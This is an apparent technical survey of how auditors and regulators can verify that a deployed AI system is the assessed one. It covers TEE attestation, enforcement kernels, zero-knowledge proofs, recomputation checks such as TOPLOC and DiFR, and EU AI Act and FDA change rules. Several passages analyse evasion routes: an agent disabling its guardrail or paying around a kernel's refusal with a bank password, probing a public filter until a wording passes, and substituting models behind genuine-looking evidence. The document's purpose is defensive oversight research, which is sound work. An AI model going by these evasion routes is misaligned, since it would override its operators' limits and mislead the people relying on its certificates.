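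The demonstration also makes it easy to skip the check. In the printed example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency. The agent advises against it and adds the line "tee_verified: true", which is only text the agent wrote. The agent also states that the report contains its exact response, but the response in the report begins "No. Do not put the whole", while the one on screen begins "No. You should not put the entire". This may be an editing slip in the printed version, but a user who relied on the agent's assurance instead of hashing the answer on screen would miss the mismatch.

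### What Jin and colleagues warn against

Jin and colleagues repeatedly warn that nobody should treat or advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. Even an honest developer's guardrail makes mistakes. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it and try different wordings until one gets past it. A financial news bot could mislead its readers this way and still present a valid proof with every reply.

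Combining the two designs would make this harder. The authority could encrypt a secret filter so that only the TEE could read it, and publish only the filter's hash. The Cambridge auditor encrypts its test in the same way. The developer could still probe the filter by sending it messages, but the wrapper could limit and record those attempts. Users would then have to trust the authority's claim that the filter was effective.

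Jin and colleagues also warn about the agent, which runs unmeasured in the same enclave as the guardrail. If the agent can execute commands there, it might switch off the guardrail or send replies by another route. They suggest restricting what the developer loads to prompts and other files that cannot run as programs. This would severely limit many agents, which are useful because they run programs. The alternative is to keep the agent and the enforcement program on separate machines, or at least in separate TEEs.

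### Sato's enforcement kernel

*Kernel Identity and Attestation for Governing Enforcement Components* (Sato, 2026) proposes a format for evidence about a separate enforcement program. Sato calls this program the kernel, using the word in a narrower sense than this report does. An agent must send the kernel a request before it can change a record. The kernel checks the request against written policies, allows or refuses it, and signs a log entry.

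The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It has a single author and no formal standing in the IETF's standards process. Newer versions have replaced the one Sato published in June 2026, which was due to expire on 9 December 2026. The current version, from 7 September, expires on 7 March 2027. The details are still unsettled. Several required fields were accidentally left out of three successive versions, including the certificate that one of the security arguments relied on, and Sato later restored them.

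The main evidence is a manifest that the kernel signs about itself. It contains the following:

| Part of the system | What the manifest contains |
|---|---|
| The policies | A hash of each set, and one hash of all of them together |
| The list of record types that the kernel governs | A hash |
| The rules for how each type of record may change | A hash of each set of rules |
| The public keys of the kernel and the operator | A hash of each |
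| The kernel program | Version numbers, with no hash |
| The AI model behind the agent | Nothing |

The manifest therefore identifies the rules but not the program that enforces them. If an operator changed one line of the kernel so that it carried out requests the policies forbid, the policy hashes would all still match, and the version number would stay at 3.0.0 unless somebody edited it. Sato expects the hardware to measure the kernel's software at start-up, but the manifest has no field for the result. Adding one, backed by a hardware report, would be simple and would fix the most serious weakness. The draft leaves open whether agents should also have to prove which model weights they run.

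At deployment, the operator signs a certificate for the kernel's key, so the operator is the endorser, rather than a chip maker or certifier. This is reasonable if the purpose is to let a company's own agents recognise its kernel, but for the public it means that the operator vouches for itself. The certificate also states whether secure hardware holds the key. A false statement would break the draft's rules, but someone reading the manifest could not detect it. An authority could instead act as the endorser and sign only for kernels whose program it had assessed.

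The log is the most useful part for a certifier. The kernel signs an entry for each event, including refusals, and when a record changes, the entry identifies the policies in force at the time. An auditor could therefore work out months later why the kernel allowed something. Signing each entry exposes alterations but not deletions, so under a companion draft the entries would go to a public transparency service. None of this helps if the operator has altered the kernel, because an altered kernel can sign false entries.

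Sato also forbids tying the evidence to the key that secures a connection, whereas MITRE's framework requires it. Sato argues that an attacker may steal a connection key but cannot forge the kernel's signature while secure hardware protects the kernel's own key. That is true, but an operator could still forward a genuine manifest from an idle kernel while another program handles the requests. An agent could detect this only by demanding a signed log entry for its own request.

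### Was it present, did it run, and did the system obey it?

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tests a check for presence in a simulation of eight organizations whose agents send one another requests. When a request first entered the network, the software compared the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions. This caught every swapped model. Without any defences, no swaps were stopped. But the software did not repeat the comparison for agents that the request reached later. It also identified tools by name, so a tool with altered code under the same name would presumably have passed.

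Nguyen and Husain added a separate check on each tool call, outside the model's control. With all their defences switched on, the system contained 84 percent of attacks, up from 43 percent. The comparisons ran inside one program without signed reports, so the results show how useful such checks are when the reported values are accurate.

The three main proposals provide different evidence on each point:

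| | Was the component present? | Did it run on this request? | Did the system obey its verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits*, test only | The model was present in the test TEE | No evidence about users' requests | No verdict to obey |
| *Attestable Audits*, with the deployment step | Yes, for the model | Yes, for each answer with a signed record | No verdict to obey |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Yes for the wrapper, no for Llama Guard 3's weights | Yes, if the agent cannot bypass the wrapper | For replies, only if the wrapper's code blocks what the filter rejects |
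| Sato's kernel | The kernel attests to its policies but not its own program | A signed log entry shows this, if the kernel is unaltered | The log records the decision, not what happened elsewhere |

The hardest thing to prove is that the system acts on the filter's verdict. The signed data in Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't include that verdict, so users have to read the wrapper's code to learn what happens when the filter flags something. This is manageable for text, because the reply has to pass through the wrapper, which can withhold it.

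Actions are harder, because an agent may have another way to carry them out. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which buys supplies for a company, now has a payment limit of $500 and asks to pay $900. The kernel refuses and signs a log entry recording the refusal. If the agent also has the password to the company's bank account, it can still make the payment. The authority would see that an unaltered kernel ran on the request and reached the right verdict, even though the $900 was paid.

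The best remedy is to give the kernel the only credential that the bank accepts. A payment that the kernel refuses then cannot go through, so if the authority has evidence that the kernel is unaltered, it can infer that the system obeys the kernel's decisions. Sato's June version contains a similar rule, that agents may change governed records only through the kernel, but an authority would need to confirm that each deployment follows it. Here, that would mean checking with the bank that no other login or key can make payments.

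If an operator can't close every route around the kernel, the authority can compare the kernel's log with the bank's records. Any payment without a matching approval means somebody bypassed the kernel. This check detects the violation only after the money has left, but it works even if the agent is unmeasured. The authority should get the records directly from the bank, since an operator that bypassed its own kernel could also omit the payment from any records it supplied.

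## Proving or recomputing individual answers

Evidence from a TEE depends on the hardware that signs it, and an operator that owns the hardware may be able to forge the evidence. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking the computation behind an individual answer, regardless of which machine ran it. The provider can supply a mathematical proof that the answer follows from specific weights, or commit to a record of the model's internal values as it generates the answer. The auditor can also rerun the assessed model and compare the results.

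### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement has the form

C(x, w) = y

where x is the input, y is the answer, w is the secret weights, and C is the public list of calculations that combines them. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, present ZKMLOps, a framework for using such proofs in audits. The provider and the auditor go through four steps:

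1. The provider converts the model into additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and replaces other functions with lookup tables.
2. It hashes the converted model, including the weights, and publishes the hash. This commits the provider to those weights without revealing them.
3. For a particular input and answer, it computes a proof tied to the hash, the input and the answer.
4. The auditor checks the proof, which took less than half a second in their tests. A provider that used other weights could not, in practice, produce a valid one.

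A certification authority could calculate the hash itself during its assessment. A valid proof would then show that the assessed weights give this answer to this input, and the authority would not have to trust any chip.

However, the proof applies to the converted model, which differs slightly from the original. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error at up to one part in a thousand. A chatbot normally runs on GPUs that round differently, so it may occasionally choose a word that the converted model would not. An honest provider then couldn't prove its own answer. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes reproducing the GPU's rounding inside a proof as an open problem. It is a working draft on treaty verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

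Proofs are also slow to produce:

| Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income data | 110 | 0.6 seconds |
| Small neural network for credit risk | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| MobileNet-v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B, with the 2025 system zkTorch | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| Llama-2-13B, with the 2024 system zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |

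Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the first three on a desktop computer. Without a proof, the logistic regression takes about five millionths of a second, so proving it took over 100,000 times as long. Their MobileNet figure comes from a single run and looks surprisingly fast. Cankaya cites an older system that needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with at most a tenth as much arithmetic as MobileNet. A certifier should time its own model before relying on the eight-second figure.

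Estimates of the time needed to prove a language model's answer range from minutes to weeks. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) multiplies zkLLM's times by 2,000 output tokens and gets 23 days to generate the proof and 18 days to validate it. Cankaya assumes that one proof covers the whole text, which takes about 13 minutes. Cankaya and *DiFR* treat zkLLM's figure of 803 seconds as the time to produce a proof, whereas *TOPLOC* treats it as the time to check one. Cankaya's assumption suits an audit better, because once the answer exists, a single pass through the model can cover every token in it.

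A thirteen-minute proof is far too slow for every answer but may be acceptable for a random sample. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 GPUs that sets aside 100 of them for proofs. Those 100 could prove about 11,000 answers a day, and if every proof succeeded, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of answers came from the wrong model. This estimate is probably optimistic. In another paper he gives the average request as about 6,000 tokens, which would at least triple the proving time, and zkLLM reports no tests on models larger than 13 billion parameters.

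The proofs that Scaramuzza and colleagues timed also rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. An authority that wanted its evidence to remain reliable for decades would need a different kind of proof, which is larger and slower to check.

### The deployment integrity gap

A proof about an audited model doesn't show that customers are using that model, and neither does an attested audit with no check at deployment. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap.

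Their main example is a bank that has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. Suppose the auditor picks an application from an approved test set, and the bank proves that the approved model gives it a score of 640. Later, a real applicant gets a score of 590 from a newer, unapproved model. The bank's proof is still valid, but it covers only the test application.

Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest three remedies: remote attestation of the running service, signed logs of the files that servers load, and a chain of hashes covering every input and output. The chain is the most useful to an auditor who doesn't trust the hardware. The auditor could pick the real applicant's score from it and demand a proof, which the bank could not produce.

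The size of the gap therefore depends on who chooses which answers to check, and when. If the auditor chooses from answers that customers have already received, the bank risks detection each time it uses a substitute model. The bank can use any model for customers if it only ever proves answers to test inputs.

### Committed feature traces

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) applies the same principle to evidence that takes much less computation to produce. The provider must commit to its evidence about an answer before it knows which parts the auditor will examine.

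The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. At each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at one published layer of the model. It hashes the records and combines the hashes into a 32-byte value, which it sends with the answer. The auditor then picks tokens at random, and the provider reveals their features. If the provider changed them after sending the answer, they would no longer match the 32-byte value. The auditor compares the revealed features with published reference values for the genuine model and rejects the answer if they differ too much on average.

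Liu tested the protocol on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It rejected all 17 substitutes, including some that he fine-tuned to imitate the genuine model's features. The closest imitation scored 4.19, above the rejection threshold of 1.509. He also tested 11 of the substitutes against a version of an earlier scheme, SVIP, in which the auditor asks for internal values after the provider has answered. That version caught none of them, because the provider could serve users from the substitute and answer the auditor from the genuine model.

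Recording the features added at most 2.1 percent to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5 percent when it handled one at a time.

The detection results are less conclusive than they look. Liu set the threshold at the highest score among the 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could have failed. He calculates that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6 percent.

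Liu calculates that no invented set of 32 features could score below 44 on the smallest model. This is hard to reconcile with the honest runs, in which the provider also revealed 32 features per token but scored no higher than 1.509. The most likely explanation is that the honest runs used the same prompts from which Liu had taken the reference values. If so, the experiments do not show how an honest answer to an ordinary user's question would score.

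Liu's protocol would not detect a provider that sends users the substitute's answer while running the genuine model in parallel to produce the features, because the commitment doesn't prove that the features came from the answer. Liu argues that a provider would have little reason to do this, since on his server it took 97 percent as long as honest service. That should deter a provider that wants to save money, but not one that wants a model with fewer refusals and is willing to pay to run both. Liu also does not claim to catch a fully retrained substitute, and he tested no model close to the size of a leading company's models.

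### Running the model again

An authority that kept the assessed weights can calculate the internal values itself, so it needs no published reference values. The provider records each request, including the full prompt, settings and answer. The auditor picks some of these records and runs each prompt and its finished answer through the reference model.

Recomputing an answer is faster than generating it. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but once the whole answer is known, the auditor can process every position in parallel. *DiFR* puts the speedup at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained partly on computers its developers didn't control, puts it at up to a hundred times.

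Recomputing an answer can produce different numbers even when the operator is honest. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, because the order of their additions varies with the hardware, the software and the server's load.

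*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that changing how many texts a model processed together shifted its embeddings (the lists of numbers that some models produce to represent a text) by about one ten-millionth at 32-bit precision, one ten-thousandth at 16-bit, and up to 0.03 in one 8-bit format. Such small shifts can change which token ranks highest, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

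The auditor therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate. TOPLOC, the method that Ong and colleagues propose, compares only the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least. The provider stores these once every 32 tokens, in 258 bytes. The auditor recalculates them and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size:

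| Comparison | Exponents that differ, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or software | 28 at most |
| Ong and colleagues' threshold | 38 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| A different model | 125 at least |

The threshold falls between the honest runs and the altered ones. TOPLOC also applies limits to the remaining digits. Ong and colleagues report perfect accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after seeing the errors in these experiments, so new hardware or longer answers could produce false alarms.

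TOPLOC can detect a changed system prompt, a change that tests of a hosted model's answers often mistake for a changed model. But Ong and colleagues warn that small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder to catch, and that the margin for distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculation is small. Failing to catch slight fine-tuning would be a serious gap in a safety certificate, since such tuning may be enough to weaken a model's refusals.

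TOPLOC also can't show which model wrote the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run that answer once through the genuine model to obtain the right internal values. *DiFR* describes such evidence as proof that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated the text.

### Checking the choice of each token

*DiFR* closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, which gives every possible token i the same random bonus gᵢ on both sides. The provider should choose the token with the highest value of

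ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. The auditor calculates these totals on the reference model and measures how far the provider's token falls short of the best one. Suppose "river" has a total of 7.31, "stream" has 7.30 and "bank" has 5.20. If the provider's answer has "stream", the shortfall is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "bank", the shortfall is 2.11, and something else is probably wrong.

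With an honest provider, more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the approved model on all hardware and software it considers acceptable and records the shortfalls. It then averages the provider's shortfalls over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than that of nearly all honest batches. The researchers measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent or less.

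The method detected 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. The method can detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, whereas Cai and colleagues' tests on text alone did little better than chance against 8-bit copies of small models. A second version compares compressed internal values and needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but like TOPLOC it doesn't check what generated the answer.

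When the researchers accepted several hardware set-ups for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the basic test could no longer reliably detect a change as small as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it could when the auditor's set-up matched the provider's. The researchers also left one popular software library out of the main comparison because it differed from another by about as much as the 8-bit working memory did. A certifier must likewise decide which software and precision count as the assessed version, and should specify them in the certificate.

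The seed also has to come from the user or from a rule fixed in advance. A provider that could choose it afterwards might try different seeds until the model gave the answer the provider wanted.

### Whether exact replay is practical

Any tolerance leaves some room to cheat, so an exact match would be better evidence. *DiFR* acknowledges that exact replay is simple when the provider and the auditor use the same hardware and specially written software. But real services mix several types of GPU with custom software, and the paper predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary there. Making the results independent of how many requests a server handles together also reduced throughput by about 20 percent in a 2025 implementation.

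Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. Ordinary inference software gave him identical results, bit for bit, as long as he kept these conditions the same:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the service uses
- how the model is divided between GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together at each step

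Only the last of these varies from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software lets parallel calculations add to a total in whatever order they finish.

The auditor doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one part of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million values the program calculated matched the GPU's exactly. He estimates that about three server processors could supply the raw arithmetic to recheck 3,200 answers a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many processors. Before that increase, his pessimistic estimate for more and much longer answers is 275 processors, but his figures give about 460 at the 60 percent utilization he assumes.

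The two sides agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over how much a provider will record and standardize. Cankaya is designing for treaties between rival states, where a government might hide messages or extra computation within the rounding tolerance. A certifier usually wants to catch a different model or a changed setting. Either makes a much larger difference, so a statistical test should be enough for most certificates.

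Exact replay is becoming more realistic. Cankaya cites a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its V4 models use repeatable software with minimal overhead. An operator that already runs such software could agree to exact checks on matching GPUs without giving up much. The processor-only method is further off because Cankaya has not yet extended it to the mixture-of-experts design, which most leading models use and in which only part of the model handles each token.

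### Costs, secrecy and omissions

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Committed features | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 13 minutes of GPU time for 2,048 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model | Up to 2.1% on a busy server, for every answer | One pass through the reference model per sampled answer |
| Secrecy of the weights | The auditor never needs them | The auditor sees some internal features | The auditor needs a copy |
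| What a pass shows | The committed weights give this answer to this input | The revealed features resemble the genuine model's | The assessed model would have given this answer, within the tolerance |

Recomputation is the best choice for an authority that already holds the assessed weights. It takes far less computing than a proof and gives stronger evidence than Liu's features. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computing when a provider refuses to share its weights, or when the model is small, as many credit models and safety filters are. These proofs can keep the weights private, but the model's design usually has to be public.

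All three methods need the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside auditors may have no access to the systems that serve each request. Recomputation also shows the auditor what users wrote, so a service that handles medical or legal questions would need users' consent or a secure place to run the checks. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the prompt as well as the weights.

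None of the methods covers the system prompt automatically. A proof that certain weights turned an input into an answer doesn't show that the input began with the assessed prompt. The auditor has to check that separately, for example by comparing a hash of the input's opening text with the hash of the assessed prompt.

Output filters make replay harder. If a filter replaces a dangerous answer with a refusal, the model did not write the text the user received, so replaying the model alone would flag an honest provider. The provider therefore has to record the answer before and after filtering, and the auditor has to rerun the filter as well as the model. An audit that did not rerun the filter would miss its deletion, as tests of word choice do.

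The most serious gap is that the auditor cannot check answers the provider leaves out of its records. If the provider serves ten million answers but records nine million, an auditor who samples the records will never examine the other million, which may come from undeclared servers. For treaties, Cankaya proposes devices on the data centre's network cables that hash all the traffic, with guards and sensors to stop data leaving by another route. The provider would then have to account for any stretch of traffic the auditor picked.

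A certifier could get much of the benefit with less effort by using receipts. The provider would sign each answer and publish a daily hash covering all the answers in its records. Volunteers could then send their signed answers to the authority, which would check that the records include them. A missing answer would prove the records incomplete, because rounding differences could not explain its absence.

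## The EU AI Act and US medical device rules: which changes void an approval

Hashes, attestation reports and recomputed answers can show that a deployed system differs from the assessed one, but not whether the difference matters legally. An operator that patches its software every week needs to know which changes require a new assessment. In the European Union, that depends on whether a change counts as a "substantial modification". US medical device law offers a well-developed alternative.

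### What counts as a substantial modification

The EU AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that meets two conditions:

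- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The definition doesn't mention files. A provider could replace every file without making a substantial modification, or make one without touching any of them.

Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is worded more loosely than the article and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals aren't binding, but they guide interpretation, so a cautious provider will reassess more often than the article requires.

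The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the existing customer just keeps using the modified system. For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition of a substantial modification to a retailer's hiring tool. The vendor had assessed the tool for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then also uses it to judge promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are likely to meet the definition.

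Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which could change how it treats different groups. The retailer might also lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. CERRE finds that the classification depends heavily on what the initial assessment anticipated, so providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A plan worded only as "we may install a better model" would, if accepted, exempt model replacement, which is the change that certificates are most needed to catch.

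### Who decides, and what a notified body may inspect

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body (an assessor designated by a member state). Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant technical standards. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure for their own sector, which may involve a notified body.

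The vendor of a hiring tool therefore decides for itself whether a change was substantial and, if it was, repeats its own assessment. No outside certification authority holds a reference copy.

Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body that does take part examines the technical documentation, can obtain the training and test data, and can demand further tests or run them itself. It gets access to the trained model only if it needs that access to assess conformity and has exhausted other reasonable means. It could therefore lack the weights, which an authority needs for most of the stronger checks on a hosted model.

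After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management and may test the system again. The provider has to report planned changes that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the notified body decides whether each change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For regulated products, the sector's rules on changes apply instead.

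Annex VII gives the notified body access to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but it doesn't mention the data centres that serve the public. The notified body could therefore retest a faithful copy of the assessed system in the provider's laboratory while customers used a different one. Nevada's gaming agents, by contrast, can take a machine off the casino floor to examine it.

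Public authorities have wider powers. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. Its officials can inspect remotely or on site, copy data, seal premises, and order an operator to give access to its AI systems and explain them. They can also bring in outside experts. An operator that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision risks periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. Officials can enter premises only in the Union, so they would have to rely on remote access to inspect a server in Virginia.

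### Whether the Act requires technical proof

The Act requires a provider to document its software versions, keep logs and sign a declaration that identifies the system. It does not require a hash, an attestation report or any other technical evidence that the running system is the documented one. Its preamble suggests cryptographic methods for proving where AI-generated content came from, but not for proving which system is running.

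The law could be used to demand such proof. The AI Office can order access to a system and could use that power to ask for an attestation report, and a technical standard could make such reports routine. The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A hiring-tool vendor that rents a language model could use that agreement to insist on notice of every new version. Without that notice, the vendor may not know that its product has changed, because no major model provider gives the public a way to link an answer to the evaluated version.

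### Which duties apply in December 2026

None of the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the requirements were due to start. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to individually listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Machinery will follow its own sector's rules.

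Article 43 is outside the postponed sections, but a provider has no requirements to assess its system against until those sections apply. The Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for general-purpose models already apply, but neither requires anyone to compare a deployed system with an assessed one. Existing medical device law still applies.

The amendments also exempt some older systems from the new rules. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. A "significant change" to the design ends the exemption.

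This makes it hard to establish whether a system is still the same one, because there is no assessed version to compare it with. Suppose a vendor starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and replaces its language model in 2029. To decide whether the design has changed significantly, an authority needs to know what the tool contained in 2027, and the vendor has a financial reason to say that little has changed. Lodging a hash of each file with a third party before the deadline would cost almost nothing and would at least show whether the files had changed.

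### Same system or same files

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act already relies on a theory of when a changing system remains the same system. He makes the theory explicit by adapting a philosophical account of human-made objects. On his account, an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay the same:

- its function, or what it is for
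- its trustworthiness profile, which is the set of requirements it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and robustness
- its trustworthiness level, a combined measure of how well it meets them

The level can be divided into bands, so that a small drop in accuracy prompts a reassessment only if it moves the system into a lower band. In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients get priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system every night for a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system. Ferrario disagrees because the new constraints and explanations alter the profile, though he would accept the claim if the provider had planned the changes.

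Suppose someone finds a security flaw in the library that reads this system's files. The fix requires the provider to save the weights, code, prompt and filter list in a new format. The numbers in the weights and the words in the prompt stay the same, but all four hashes change. A server that used to report e61b now reports, say, 90ad.

This is no longer the assessed version under a hash comparison, but it is the same system under Ferrario's test because its function, profile and level are unchanged. The Act probably gives the same answer as Ferrario, although the recital's operating-system example might lead a careful provider to check.

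It is hard to establish that the behaviour hasn't changed. If the provider runs 10,000 test cases before and after the patch and gets identical answers, it can be 95 percent confident that the patch altered fewer than about 3 in 10,000 answers, provided the test cases resemble real ones. But a back door with a secret trigger would almost certainly pass the same test, and it would change the hash just as the patch did.

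An authority therefore needs to compare both hashes and behaviour. When the hash differs, it can examine the change, repeat the relevant tests and add 90ad to its list of reference values. If it relied on hashes alone, it would punish operators for fixing security flaws, but without hashes an operator could install anything that passed the tests.

Hashes can also match in cases that should get legal scrutiny. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and a second uses that score to set the ward's alarm threshold. When the first vendor retrains its system under a plan it declared in advance, the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. In another of CERRE's cases, a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chatbot system without altering the underlying model.

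| Change | Do the existing files still match? | Does the Act require an assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch with no effect on behaviour | No | Probably not |
| Planned retraining of the surgical risk score | No | Probably not |
| Lower cut-off for a hiring shortlist | No, if the hash covers the settings | Unclear |
| Ward alarms that rely on the retrained score | Yes | Unclear |
| General-purpose chatbot system used to rank applicants | Yes | Yes, because the purpose is now high-risk |

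Ferrario also points out that the Act has no rule for deciding whether two stand-alone systems in use at the same time are legally the same. If a reseller offers a system under another name and the original causes an accident, an authority has to decide whether the reseller's version must be withdrawn too. The same question arises when a company offers one model through a chatbot and a developer interface with different filters. Under his checklist, an auditor would compare the two systems' purpose, profile and current level, and record where they differ.

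The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario hasn't tested it as a compliance procedure. Its weakest part is the combined level, because he allows a temporary decline on one measure if the others remain high. A provider that chose the weights could offset a weaker safety filter with better accuracy. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a single-author proposal for digital operating licences, normally requires a high-risk system to reach the threshold on each measure, which is the better rule for safety.

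Standard reporting would make these comparisons easier. Ferrario expected an official template for monitoring plans in February 2026, but the amended Act gives the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, define sameness by a maximum failure rate. An authority sets the rate and a range of conditions, and the provider shows statistically that the system stays below that rate. After a material update, anyone with suitable access can repeat the test without seeing the weights, and a failed retest invalidates the certificate.

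This suits the security patch, since the certificate never depended on the files. But the proposal's main example is an automatic braking system with a permitted failure rate, taken from aviation, of one in a billion per hour. The proposal would guarantee the result with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for the error in an average. To measure a rate to within one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, that formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ independent samples.

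The method estimates rare failures by fitting a bell curve to the system's confidence scores, which needs far fewer tests. In the cited validation, its estimates were within 1 percent of the true values. That is good for a quick method, but an error that size could be ten million times larger than a one-in-a-billion limit. A limit of one failure in a thousand would be realistic, because about 4,600 tests without a failure would support it with 99 percent confidence.

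Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks. A provider that recognised the retest could send it to the certified version, so the certificate would still require evidence of which system answered.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. Manufacturers normally need a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and repeated submissions would be burdensome for software that they retrain often. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make the changes it describes without another submission.

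In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, provide a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its risks and benefits. The protocol has to include the pass mark, so manufacturers can't choose one after seeing the results.

Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart, had such a plan before the 2022 law. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a plan. For this type of device, the FDA requires a protocol that specifies how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and which tests and acceptance criteria apply to changes within the plan.

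In an invented example, a plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software on more heart scans if at least 90 percent of the resulting images are good enough for a diagnosis. The manufacturer can send hospitals a new version that scores 93 percent at once, but not one that scores 88 percent. A version that also guides lung scans is outside the plan, however well it performs.

The EU exemption has a similar purpose, but the FDA reviews the plan before anyone relies on it. When an EU provider assesses itself, no outsider has to approve the plan, so a vague one may go unchallenged until something goes wrong.

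A change plan also alters what a certifier has to verify, because the approval covers a series of versions, most of which don't exist when the regulator signs. No single hash can represent them all, so the manufacturer would have to register a new reference value, with the test results, each time it released a version under the plan. The plan alone doesn't show which version a particular hospital is running.

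### US access to models before release

The US government now examines some general-purpose models before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, so companies have reason to doubt that the process is entirely voluntary.

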